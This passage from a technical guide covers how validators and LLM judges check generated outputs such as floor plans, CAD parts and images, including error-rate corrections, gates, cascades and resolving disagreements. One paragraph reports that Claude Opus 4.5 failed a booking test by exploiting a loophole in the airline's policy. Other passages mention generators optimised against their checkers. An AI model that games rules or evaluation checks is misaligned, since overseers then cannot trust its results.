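Collecting a hundred times as many automatic verdicts narrows the margin only from 5.4 to 4.1 points, because the uncertainty in f and r remains. A poor checker also widens the interval, since the formula divides by (1 − f − r)². If f and r were both 0.40, 1 − f − r would be 0.2, and any sampling error in A would be five times as large in the estimate of H.

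Lee and colleagues added small adjustments for limited samples and tested the result in simulations with f = 0.30, r = 0.10, 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the checker's errors cancelled out.

Even a corrected interval usually leaves out variation from the judging protocol. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard intervals ignore the effects of prompt wording, the randomness setting and the choice of judge. This problem gets worse with more data. If one wording gives a pass rate of 60 per cent and another gives 64, a developer who uses only the first on 100,000 outputs will get a very narrow interval around 60 that excludes 64.

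### Comparing two generators

If a checker has the same false-accept rate f and false-reject rate r for two generators, it multiplies the difference between their pass rates by 1 − f − r. With 20 per cent false accepts and 5 per cent false rejects, true rates of 90 and 65 per cent appear as 87.5 and 68.75 per cent, so a 25-point gap becomes 18.75 points. The comparison distortion D, which Li and colleagues used in their counting audit, is −6.25 points. The order is still right, but small differences become harder to detect. If the random variation in the pass rates stays about the same, a developer needs roughly 1.8 times as many outputs (1/0.75²) to detect a given true difference.

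When the checker's error rates differ between generators, its scores can reverse their true order. In the next example, generator B's bad plans mostly have corridors that are slightly too narrow, a flaw that a visual judge often misses.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good plans | 70% | 65% |
| False accept rate | 10% | 30% |
| False reject rate | 5% | 5% |
| Reported pass rate | 69.5% | 72.3% |
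| Corrected with A's error rates | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| Corrected with each generator's own error rates | 70.0% | 65.0% |

If a developer measured the judge's error rates only on generator A and applied them to both generators, the wrong result would look slightly stronger. Measuring the error rates separately for each generator removes the bias but requires more labels. With 1,000 verdicts, 100 labelled good plans and 100 labelled bad ones for each generator, the estimated difference would be 5 points, plus or minus about 9, which is too uncertain to tell which generator is better.

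*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger reversal in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
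| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (1 − f − r was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates therefore produced an estimate that seemed precise but was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. Using separate error rates avoided this false precision, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

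Fiedler recommends comparing the values of 1 − f − r for the two models before using the same correction for both. In biology, the values were clearly different. In mathematics, the data were consistent with equal values, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the two models were almost equally accurate. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates, but the lack of one doesn't show that sharing them is safe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that allows a judge's error rates to vary between groups of outputs, which could help when developers know which properties affect the judge.

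A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank two generators in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if a judge agrees with the reference labels on 95 per cent of a generator's outputs, the score it gives can still be up to 5 points too high or too low. If it overrates one generator and underrates another, it can reverse a true difference of almost 10 points.

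They also describe a case in which the ranking is reversed. A judge marks yes/no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and every model answers correctly wherever the judge does. The models then lose marks only when they correctly disagree with the judge, so the best model comes last.

### Many constraints on one output

Errors on single constraints add up over a whole plan, as they did for single rooms. If a valid plan has to meet twenty constraints and the checker independently has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it on each one, the plan passes with probability 0.98²⁰ = 0.67, so about a third of valid plans fail. To keep the false reject rate for whole plans at 2 per cent, the rate on each constraint could be only about 0.1 per cent.

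The errors are rarely independent. If they all occurred in the same plans, only 2 per cent of good plans would fail, and if no two occurred in the same plan, 40 per cent would. The error rate for whole outputs therefore has to be measured on whole outputs.

The false accept rate also depends on how many constraints a plan breaks. Suppose the checker misses any one violation 20 per cent of the time. A plan with one violation passes if the checker misses it and raises no false alarm on the other 19 constraints, which happens 13.6 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.98¹⁹). A plan with two violations passes only 2.8 per cent of the time. A generator whose bad plans usually have a single fault will have a higher false accept rate than one whose bad plans have several, even if the checker is equally accurate on every constraint.

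### When failures are rare

Developers who monitor a finished product usually want to find the few bad outputs among many good ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are bad, and a judge catches them all but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It then flags 4,995 good outputs along with the 100 bad ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only about 2 per cent. To reach a precision of 50 per cent, the judge could wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of good outputs.

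The Rogan-Gladen correction does not help much here. Even if people labelled 1,000 good outputs to measure the 5 per cent false-positive rate, the measurement would have a margin of about 1.4 points. The estimated share of bad outputs would then be 0.1 per cent, with the same margin, which is useless. Checking a sample of the flagged outputs by hand gives a much more accurate estimate of how many flags are right, but it cannot reveal the bad outputs that the judge missed.

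*HALLMARK* (2026) found the same problem in tools that look for made-up references in scientific papers. If about 2 per cent of references are made up, one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best language-model verifiers is correct. For the most aggressive verifiers, fewer than one flag in 35 is correct, although they detect at least 87 per cent of the made-up references. These figures imply that they also flag about 60 per cent or more of genuine references. How common made-up references are affects whether a verifier is worth using, but not how the verifiers rank.

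#### The MagicSchool study

MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use, had too many false alarms in its monitoring. Its judges look for failures such as cut-off responses, mathematical errors and excessive praise, and analysts review what they flag. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second model did not confirm 94 per cent of those flags.

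The team made three changes to a set of 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure:

- **Repeated runs:** most judges now run up to three, four or five times on the same response and flag it only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, which keeps the cost low.
- **Choice of model:** the team chose the judge model separately for each kind of failure.
- **Stricter conditions for a flag:** the new instructions reserve a flag for clear, material failures. The old instructions for excessive praise, for example, could flag any response with three phrases of praise. In the new version, that count is not enough on its own.

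The team tested the judges on 2,482 artificial cases before and after the changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Cases with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |

Errors also add up across judges. In the first column, each judge flagged only 7.7 per cent of the cases on average, but 84 per cent of the cases received at least one flag. To check that the new versions of the judges had not become too lenient, the team ran them on 570 artificial responses with obvious, severe failures. They caught all of them, whereas some of the old versions had missed up to 27 per cent of the failures they were meant to catch.

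The improvement in precision is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier flags, checked all the later ones by hand, and chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases. It also did not test the three changes separately, so the effect of each is unknown. The results on severe failures show little about how well the judges catch milder ones. Some judges were tested on only 12 severe failures, so a judge that misses a quarter of such failures could still have passed by luck.

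Not all of these changes suit hard constraints. For six of the judges, the new instructions require a failure to dominate the response, so a single instance is not enough. This may be sensible for excessive praise, but a single overlap in a floor plan breaks the rule. Repeated runs are safer because they leave the rule unchanged, but they reduce only random errors. If a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of good outputs at random, it will flag a good output three times in a row only about 0.01 per cent of the time. Rejecting an output only if every run flags it also gives bad outputs several chances to pass, and Rohlfs and colleagues warn against this for moderation that has to block harmful content immediately.

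### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Human labels can do more than measure a checker's error rates. Suppose a checker passes 60 per cent of 10,000 plans, and architects label another 200 plans picked at random from the same generator. The architects pass 62 per cent of the 200 and the checker passes 63 per cent. The checker's higher pass rate on this sample suggests that it happens to contain slightly more good plans than usual. Prediction-powered inference uses this difference to adjust the human result:

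estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (checker's pass rate on all the other plans − checker's pass rate on the sample).

In the basic version λ is 1, so the estimate is 62 + (60 − 63) = 59 per cent. The method does not need separate values for f and r. It works as long as people label a random sample of the outputs being evaluated.

The gain in precision depends on how often the checker and the architects disagree. If they disagreed on 14 of the 200 plans, the margin is 3.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the human labels alone. The architects would have needed to label about 630 plans to get the same margin without the checker. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 58.5 per cent with a margin of 4.4 points on the same data.

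A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the interval as narrow as possible. If the verdicts are unrelated to the labels, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, even the basic version has smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the checker is perfect.

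Another test of the methods used people's choices between responses from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for 10 per cent of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set. The 90 per cent intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100, with the Rogan-Gladen correction. The 40 to 50 human labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide by the usual formula. The judges were so inaccurate on this task that they seem to have saved no labelling.

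The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over basic prediction-powered inference when the labels come from a different generator. Suppose the architects had labelled plans from an older generator, of which only 40 per cent were good, and the checker's error rates were again 10 and 5 per cent. The checker would overstate the older generator's pass rate by 4 points. Basic prediction-powered inference would subtract those 4 points from the new generator's 60 per cent pass rate and get 56, although the right answer is 58.8. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased here, provided f and r are the same for both generators. The comparisons above show that they may differ.

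### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's verdicts have a correlation ρ with the human labels, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), however many automatic verdicts the developer collects. The proof covers pass-or-fail verdicts and labels on randomly chosen outputs. They also prove that ρ² is at most a half when the judge agrees with the labels no more often than the generator succeeds, so such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

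The floor plan checker shows how the saving in labels shrinks as generators improve. When 58.8 per cent of the plans are good, the checker agrees with the labels on 93 per cent of all the plans, and each label is as informative as up to 3.7 labels used without the checker. If a better generator produces 95 per cent good plans and the checker's error rates stay the same, agreement is slightly under 95 per cent, and each label is as informative as at most 1.7. High agreement does not guarantee a saving, because a checker that passed every plan from the better generator would agree with the labels 95 per cent of the time and save no labels.

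Dorner and colleagues calculated how much a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on two language-model benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the judge more than halved that number only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and the reduction was often considerably smaller. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

The limit of two does not apply when checking an output is much easier than producing it, as it is for many hard constraints. A program can measure a corridor in a plan file far more reliably than a generator can design a flat. If a checker makes a tenth as many mistakes as the generator, the theoretical limit rises to 20. The limit of two is most likely to apply when a judge assesses a generator that is better at the task than the judge is.

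### Reporting the result

Official guidance on automatic scoring is still fairly general. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. It advises them to compare automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample, use the same grader for every model they compare, check that grader for bias, and record each change to the protocol and its effect on the results. The document does not cover how to interpret the results. It builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026.

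According to Fiedler's checklist for judge-based results, a report should state whether the scores are raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used, and whether those labels came from each model being compared. It should give the judge's error rates with intervals and explain which sources of variation each interval covers. A comparison should also report how much 1 − f − r differs between the models. If the judge is weak or its error rates differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result.

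In the first example in this section, the checker passed 600 of 1,000 plans. In a test on other plans from the same generator, it wrongly failed 5 of 100 good plans and wrongly passed 10 of 100 bad ones. A report could state these counts, followed by the corrected share of good plans, which is 58.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 53.4 to 64.3. If the checker is a judge, the report should add that the interval does not account for changes in the wording of the judge's question.

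## How should validators and judges be combined?

Developers who use both a validator and a judge need a rule for combining the two results into one decision. Suppose a validator tests two floor plans against ten hard constraints, and a judge rates how pleasant each flat would be to live in, from 0 to 1. Plan A meets nine constraints and the judge gives it 0.95, while Plan B meets all ten and gets 0.70.

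| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, half for constraints and half for quality | 0.925 | 0.85 | A |
| Gate, then quality | Rejected | 0.70 | B |
| Weighted sum, but any violation caps the total at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | B |
| Separate reports with no total | 9 of 10, quality 0.95 | 10 of 10, quality 0.70 | The client decides |

The gate is right if the constraints are hard, meaning that the client would refuse a plan that broke one, however pleasant it was. Giving the constraints more weight does not have the same effect, because the weight needed depends on how many constraints there are and how many a plan breaks. Plan B overtakes plan A once the constraints carry more than 71 per cent of the weight, but if there were 100 constraints and plan A broke only one, they would need more than 96 per cent.

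A weighted sum of validator and judge scores is appropriate if the client would accept a slightly narrow corridor in exchange for a much better flat, because corridor width is then a preference, not a hard constraint. It can also help an architect choose a draft to repair, since a plan that fails a constraint may need only one more door. Early in training, a generator may almost never meet every constraint. A gate then gives nearly all its outputs a reward of zero, so GRPO usually has no reward differences to learn from. A weighted sum creates some by giving partial credit, but the developer still needs the gate to decide which plans to deliver.

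False rejects do more harm under a gate than under a weighted sum, because a good plan that fails the check is rejected however high its quality score. When most plans are good, false rejects can make up more than half of all rejections, as in the earlier floor plan example. The developer should then improve the check or have someone review the rejected plans. Replacing the gate with a weighted sum would accept some of the good plans, but it would also accept some bad ones.

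### Gates, caps and lowest scores

Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, tested which parts of a combined checker help. Their system generates several candidate answers, discards any that fail one of a few hard checks, and ranks the rest by a blend of softer scores. They tested it on secure code, competitive programming, robot plans and questions about documents. The largest gains came from combining hard checks with choosing among candidates, which raised the safety score for code by up to 0.28. Gains were near zero or slightly negative where the first candidate was usually good already.

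Having a language model choose and weight the soft scores for each task gave no measurable improvement over equal weights, because the candidates that passed the hard checks had very similar soft scores. This suggests that developers should work on the hard checks before they adjust the weights.

Ramesh and Huang use a hard check only when the requirement is non-negotiable and the check rarely passes outputs that violate it. They treat graded properties, such as a robot's distance from a fragile object, as soft scores. A hard check also needs a low false reject rate, because no other score can restore a candidate it rejects.

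Some graders use a cap as a compromise. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, most criteria add to a weighted sum, but failing a "blocker" caps the total, for example at 0.60. Failing a gate, such as the rule against changing the project's own tests, sets the total to zero. A cap is weaker than a gate because a capped output can still beat one that meets every constraint. If another floor plan met all ten constraints but had a quality score of 0.10, its total would be 0.55, and the capped plan A would still beat it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* also limits the influence of judges, which grade some criteria in 10 of the 100 tasks and account for 0.85 per cent of the total weight.

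Quality scores can have minimum levels as well. OpenAI's developer guide *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (January 2026) gives an example in which a model designs a flyer for a coffee shop. The flyer has to pass two gates, one for following the instructions and one for exact text. It also needs at least 3 out of 5 on each of layout, style and visual quality. A flyer that scores 5, 5 and 2 fails, even though its average is 4.

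*SAGE* (2026) describes a system that turns company guidelines into structured rules. A program first checks each rule's format, and a judge then rates five aspects of the rule from 1 to 5. The system uses the lowest of these scores to decide what to do next. It rejects the rule if that score is 1, sends it to a person if the score is 2 or 3, and normally approves it if the score is at least 4.

Averaging over many outputs can undo the effect of a gate. Suppose one generator passes the gate 60 per cent of the time and its passing outputs have an average quality of 0.95, while another passes 80 per cent of the time with an average of 0.70. If each failure counts as zero, the first generator scores 0.57 and the second 0.56, so the first ranks higher even though it fails twice as often. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models' advice on industrial equipment, gives no total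 score to an answer that fails a gate, and recommends reporting every failed check. For floor plans, a developer could report the pass rate and the average quality of the passing plans separately.

Reporting validator and judge results separately also makes sense when they measure different things. In VibePrevisBench, for example, a validator compares scenes with hidden facts, and judges decide whether viewers could recognise what happens. If a reader wants a single figure from a judge, the share of cases that reach a pass mark is easier to interpret than an average of uncalibrated scores. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which describes release checks for systems that answer questions from documents, uses this share.

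### From cheap checks to costly ones

A cascade starts with the check that needs the least compute and runs each later check only on outputs that passed the one before. The floor plan validator described at the start passed 410 of 1,000 plans, so a judge placed after it would have 590 fewer plans to assess. The order affects the total compute but not which plans pass both checks, as long as neither check depends on the other's result.

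Requiring an output to pass both the validator and the judge reduces false accepts and increases false rejects. Suppose a validator passes 20 per cent of bad plans and fails 2 per cent of good ones, while a judge passes 25 per cent of bad plans and fails 10 per cent of good ones. If their errors are independent, the two together pass 5 per cent of bad plans (0.20 × 0.25) and fail 11.8 per cent of good ones (1 − 0.98 × 0.90). But if the judge passes every bad plan that the validator passes, the two together still pass 20 per cent of bad plans.

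*Grading the Unannotated* (2026) describes a cascade that labelled data for a contest on extracting job skills. A language model answered up to four yes/no questions about each pair of items. For the two most subjective questions, the researchers added a judge from another model family, which could lower a grade but never raise it. This second judge re-examined 31,557 pairs and lowered the grades of 6,449 (20 per cent), while adding about 1 per cent to the number of model calls. But in a blind review, the final labels performed almost identically to those from an earlier version with one judge, so there is little evidence that the extra judge made the labels more accurate.

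A cascade also hides false rejections by its early checks, because the rejected outputs never reach a later check. Developers can find these errors by sending a random sample of the rejected outputs to the judge or to a person.

### Giving the judge measurements

A judge can also use the validator's measurements as part of its evidence. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes such a judge in a system that designs machine parts from written requests. Claude Sonnet writes a program that builds the part, and geometry software measures its volume, outer dimensions and number of faces. Claude Opus then judges the part from the request, the code, these measurements and pictures from three angles. If Opus rejects the part, the system revises the program, up to five times. A part that is not a valid closed solid fails whatever Opus decides.

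The researchers then removed the pictures but kept the measurements. Shape error here is the average squared distance between the surfaces of the generated part and the correct one.

| | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shape error, 25 hard parts | 1.42 | 49.68 |
| Surface match, 25 hard parts (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Mean shape error, all parts | 0.74 | 18.19 |
| Median shape error, all parts | 0.48 | 0.48 |

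The median did not change, so the pictures made little difference to a typical part but seem to have prevented a few very large errors. Barkley and colleagues explain that a part can have a plausible volume and outer dimensions but the wrong shape. They describe the results for the 75 simpler parts as comparable, but the averages in the table imply that the mean error for those parts rose from about 0.5 to roughly 8. One or two badly wrong parts could account for that increase. With pictures, the judge sent only 12 of the 100 parts back for revision, so the comparison probably depends on a small number of parts.

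Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested roughly the opposite change in *ReliCAD*. Their system first checks that the part's program runs, then compares each item in the specification with records from the modelling software, and finally shows pictures to a judge, which also handles any item for which the records are inconclusive. With only the judge and pictures, the share of valid parts fell from 99.8 to 92.3 per cent, and the mean shape error rose from 0.12 to 30.77 on the study's own scale. The simpler version also chose its repairs differently, so the missing checks may not explain the whole decline.

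Together, the two studies suggest that measurements and pictures reveal different errors, but some errors are missed by both. In CADSmith, a quadcopter frame passed despite small gaps between its arms and hub, which were hard to see from the three angles. If the gaps went all the way through, a program that counted separate pieces would have found them. Yang and colleagues include such a check in DepthBenchCAD.

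A judge that receives a validator's measurements cannot independently confirm them and may compare them incorrectly with the request. If the file gives a corridor width of 0.87 m and the minimum is 0.90 m, the validator should make the comparison, and the judge should not be able to overrule it.

### Marked evidence and reference answers

Even when the output is only an image, a program can do the final calculation. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests image generators on 801 difficult prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. A judge first answers easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice, and any "no" gives the image a score of zero. For most of the hard questions, a checker then draws boxes or lines on the image. The judge decides whether each mark is in the right place, and the checker tries again if it is not. Finally, a program counts the boxes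 and adds up the numbers on the dice.

This method agreed with people on 91.5 per cent of 117 questions, compared with 68.4 per cent when the judge was asked directly. The number of disagreements fell from 37 to 10. The drawback is that the whole evaluation takes an average of 59.5 model calls per image.

If the checker cannot mark the evidence, GenOlympiad withholds the task rather than counting it as a failure. This avoids unreliable verdicts, but weaker generators had more tasks withheld, with a rank correlation of −0.92 between the withheld share and the strict score. Some of those images may have been impossible to mark because they were badly drawn, so leaving them out could inflate the weaker generators' scores.

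GenOlympiad also shows that the scoring rule can change a ranking. The strict score counts only images that pass every hard question, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. Seedream 5.0 Pro is ahead of GPT-Image-2.5 on the strict score (15.1 against 14.9) but behind on the relaxed one (28.4 against 29.6). The gap on the strict score is only one or two images, so it is weak evidence that Seedream is better.

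Judges can also do better when they have the correct answer. *ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini-2.5-Pro score images and videos in which generators had tried to solve visual problems such as mazes. The paper compared the scores Gemini gave with and without a reference answer to the average of three experts' scores.

| | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Final results: mean error | 0.294 | 0.213 |
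| Final results: agreement with experts | 70.5% | 78.6% |
| Intermediate steps: mean error | 0.319 | 0.267 |
| Intermediate steps: agreement with experts | 68.0% | 73.3% |

The judge still disagreed with the experts on more than a fifth of the final results. Reference answers also work better for mazes, which may have only one solution, than for floor plans, where many designs can satisfy the same brief. A judge that compares every plan with one architect's design could reject good alternatives, just as some overly narrow tests in SWE-bench reject correct patches.

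### Limiting what the judge decides

*SGLayout* (Chen, Pu et al., 2026) divides the work by type of constraint. A language model writes code that arranges the components of a circuit. A program first checks the structure, such as the number of components and connections. A visual judge then looks for problems that are hard to express as rules, such as obvious asymmetry or a connection that takes an odd detour. The judge does not decide exact numbers or coordinates. Finally, standard software checks manufacturing rules such as minimum spacing. The process stops at the first failed stage, because later errors may only be results of the first one.

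The researchers tested the structural checker and the judge on examples that experienced engineers had labelled. The structural checker was right on 94 of 100 layouts, but only 20 of the 100 were good. The reported precision and recall imply that it missed 2 of the 80 bad layouts and rejected 4 of the 20 good ones. That 20 per cent false reject rate is high for a gate, though with so few good layouts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. For the benchmark itself, people reviewed and corrected the structural checkers.

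The visual judge caught 27 of 28 visible defects and raised no false alarms on 28 other layouts. Fourteen of those other layouts had numerical or structural defects that the judge was not meant to flag. This is encouraging, but the judge may have passed those 14 layouts only because their defects did not change how the layouts looked.

Chen and colleagues report that their system solved 76.8 per cent of 112 tasks, compared with 50.9 per cent for the best alternative. The same kinds of checks guided the repairs and decided whether a task was solved, so some layouts may have passed only because of gaps in the checks. A held-out check would help measure how often this happened.

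### When the checkers disagree

If a validator and a judge both assess the same requirement, reviewing the cases where they disagree can reveal errors. Suppose the validator is wrong about 5 per cent of plans, the judge is wrong about 10 per cent, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 plans, they disagree on 140 and are both wrong about 5. If a person settles the 140 disagreements correctly, only 5 errors remain, compared with 50 using the validator alone. But if the error rates are the same and both are wrong about 30 plans, they disagree on only 90, and 30 errors remain after review. Fewer disagreements can therefore mean more hidden errors, so people should also review some plans on which the validator and judge agree.

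Averaging the two verdicts does not resolve a conflict. In WorldBench, averaging gave half credit for cacti that were not there. The developer needs to find out why the checkers disagreed, since even one conflict can reveal a lot. In OpenAI's flyer example, the judge passed the text, but a second check failed the flyer. That check used a model to read the text from the image and a program to compare it with a list.

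The error was in the list. The prompt and the flyer both had "20% OFF - Mon-Thu" with hyphens, but the list had a bullet point and a longer dash instead. The flyer would still fail with a corrected list, because the check also rejected the words "SUNRISE COFFEE". The prompt gives this as the shop's name but leaves it out of the required text and forbids any other words. Under the judging criteria, however, the name should appear at the top. Someone has to decide whether the name belongs on the flyer and then rewrite the prompt.

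Each cause of a conflict calls for a different response:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The validator applies its rule incorrectly | It rounds 0.87 m up to 0.9 m before testing | Fix the program and recheck earlier plans |
| The rule does not match the requirement | No rule forbids reaching the bathroom through a bedroom | Change the rule |
| The judge misreads the output | It mistakes a wardrobe for a door | Provide a closer view, or leave doors to the validator |
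| The request is ambiguous | The brief does not say whether a study counts as a bedroom | Ask the client |
| A checker returns no usable verdict | The judge gives a score of 7 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Record the fault and send the plan to a person |

The system in *AGO AI Quality Gate* marks a malformed judge score as a failure and sends the case to a person for review, without trying to infer the intended score.

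A person may also find that the written rule conflicts with the user's interests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, although Anthropic considered its solution better for the user. Whether that was a false reject depends on whether the test was meant to protect the user's interests or enforce the airline's policy.

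If developers record the cause of each conflict, they can replace repeated human decisions with rules. For example, if architects keep agreeing with the judge that a bathroom should not open only into a bedroom, the developer can write a program that checks for a route from the hall to the bathroom that avoids every bedroom. The program needs its own tests, including plans with an acceptable en suite. During repairs, SGLayout similarly records when each constraint last passed, when it last failed and whether the error is shrinking, which helps it avoid repeating a repair that does not work.

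Reviews of conflicts and doubtful scores still miss some errors. SAGE calibrates its judge with approvals that needed no edits, but these come only from cases the system sent to a person. Unless people also sample the rules SAGE approves automatically, they will not learn how many are bad.

### Choosing a checker for each constraint

A developer can choose a checker for each constraint in four steps.

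1. Find out whether a program can read what the constraint refers to. If the coordinates, code or saved state are available, use a validator. If there is only an image, ask whether the generator can also supply a structured file. Otherwise, use a model to locate the relevant objects and a program to count or compare them.
2. Test whether the written rule is complete. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a developer can apply this to a set of borderline outputs. If the experts agree with each other and with the rule, it can serve as a gate. If they agree with each other but not with the rule, the developer should rewrite it or use a judge for the part that is hard to write down. If the experts disagree with each other, someone has to settle the requirement first.
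3. Estimate the cost of a false accept, a false reject and a human review.
4. Decide whether the generator will be optimised against the checker. If it will, use a validator where possible, as Jiang and colleagues do by letting the physics engine alone decide whether a building passes. Include rules that current outputs rarely break, because optimisation may lead the generator to break them. Keep another checker out of the loop, and have people label new outputs as the generator changes.

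The third step can determine which outputs go to a person. Suppose it costs £5,000 to correct a bad floor plan after delivery, £50 to replace a good plan that was rejected, and £20 to have an architect review a plan. If a plan has probability p of being bad, accepting it costs £5,000p on average and rejecting it costs £50(1 − p). Assuming the architect is always right, accepting is cheapest when p is below 0.4 per cent, rejecting when p is above 60 per cent, and review in between. The developer can estimate p separately for plans that both checkers pass, plans that both fail, and plans on which they disagree.

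The table applies the procedure to a few constraints:

| Constraint | What the checker can read | State of the rule | Suitable checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor at least 0.90 m wide | Plan file | Clear, apart from obstacles such as radiators | Validator as a gate |
| Corridor at least 0.90 m wide | Picture only | Clear, but the width is uncertain | Measurement from the picture, with a person for widths near the limit |
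| Exactly six drawers | Picture only | Needs a definition of a drawer | Detector or marked evidence, then a program that counts |
| Sensible route to the bathroom | Plan file | Incomplete at first | Judge and human review, then a validator once the rule is clear |
| Pleasant to live in | Plan and pictures | A matter of degree | Judge's score, calibrated against people and reported separately |
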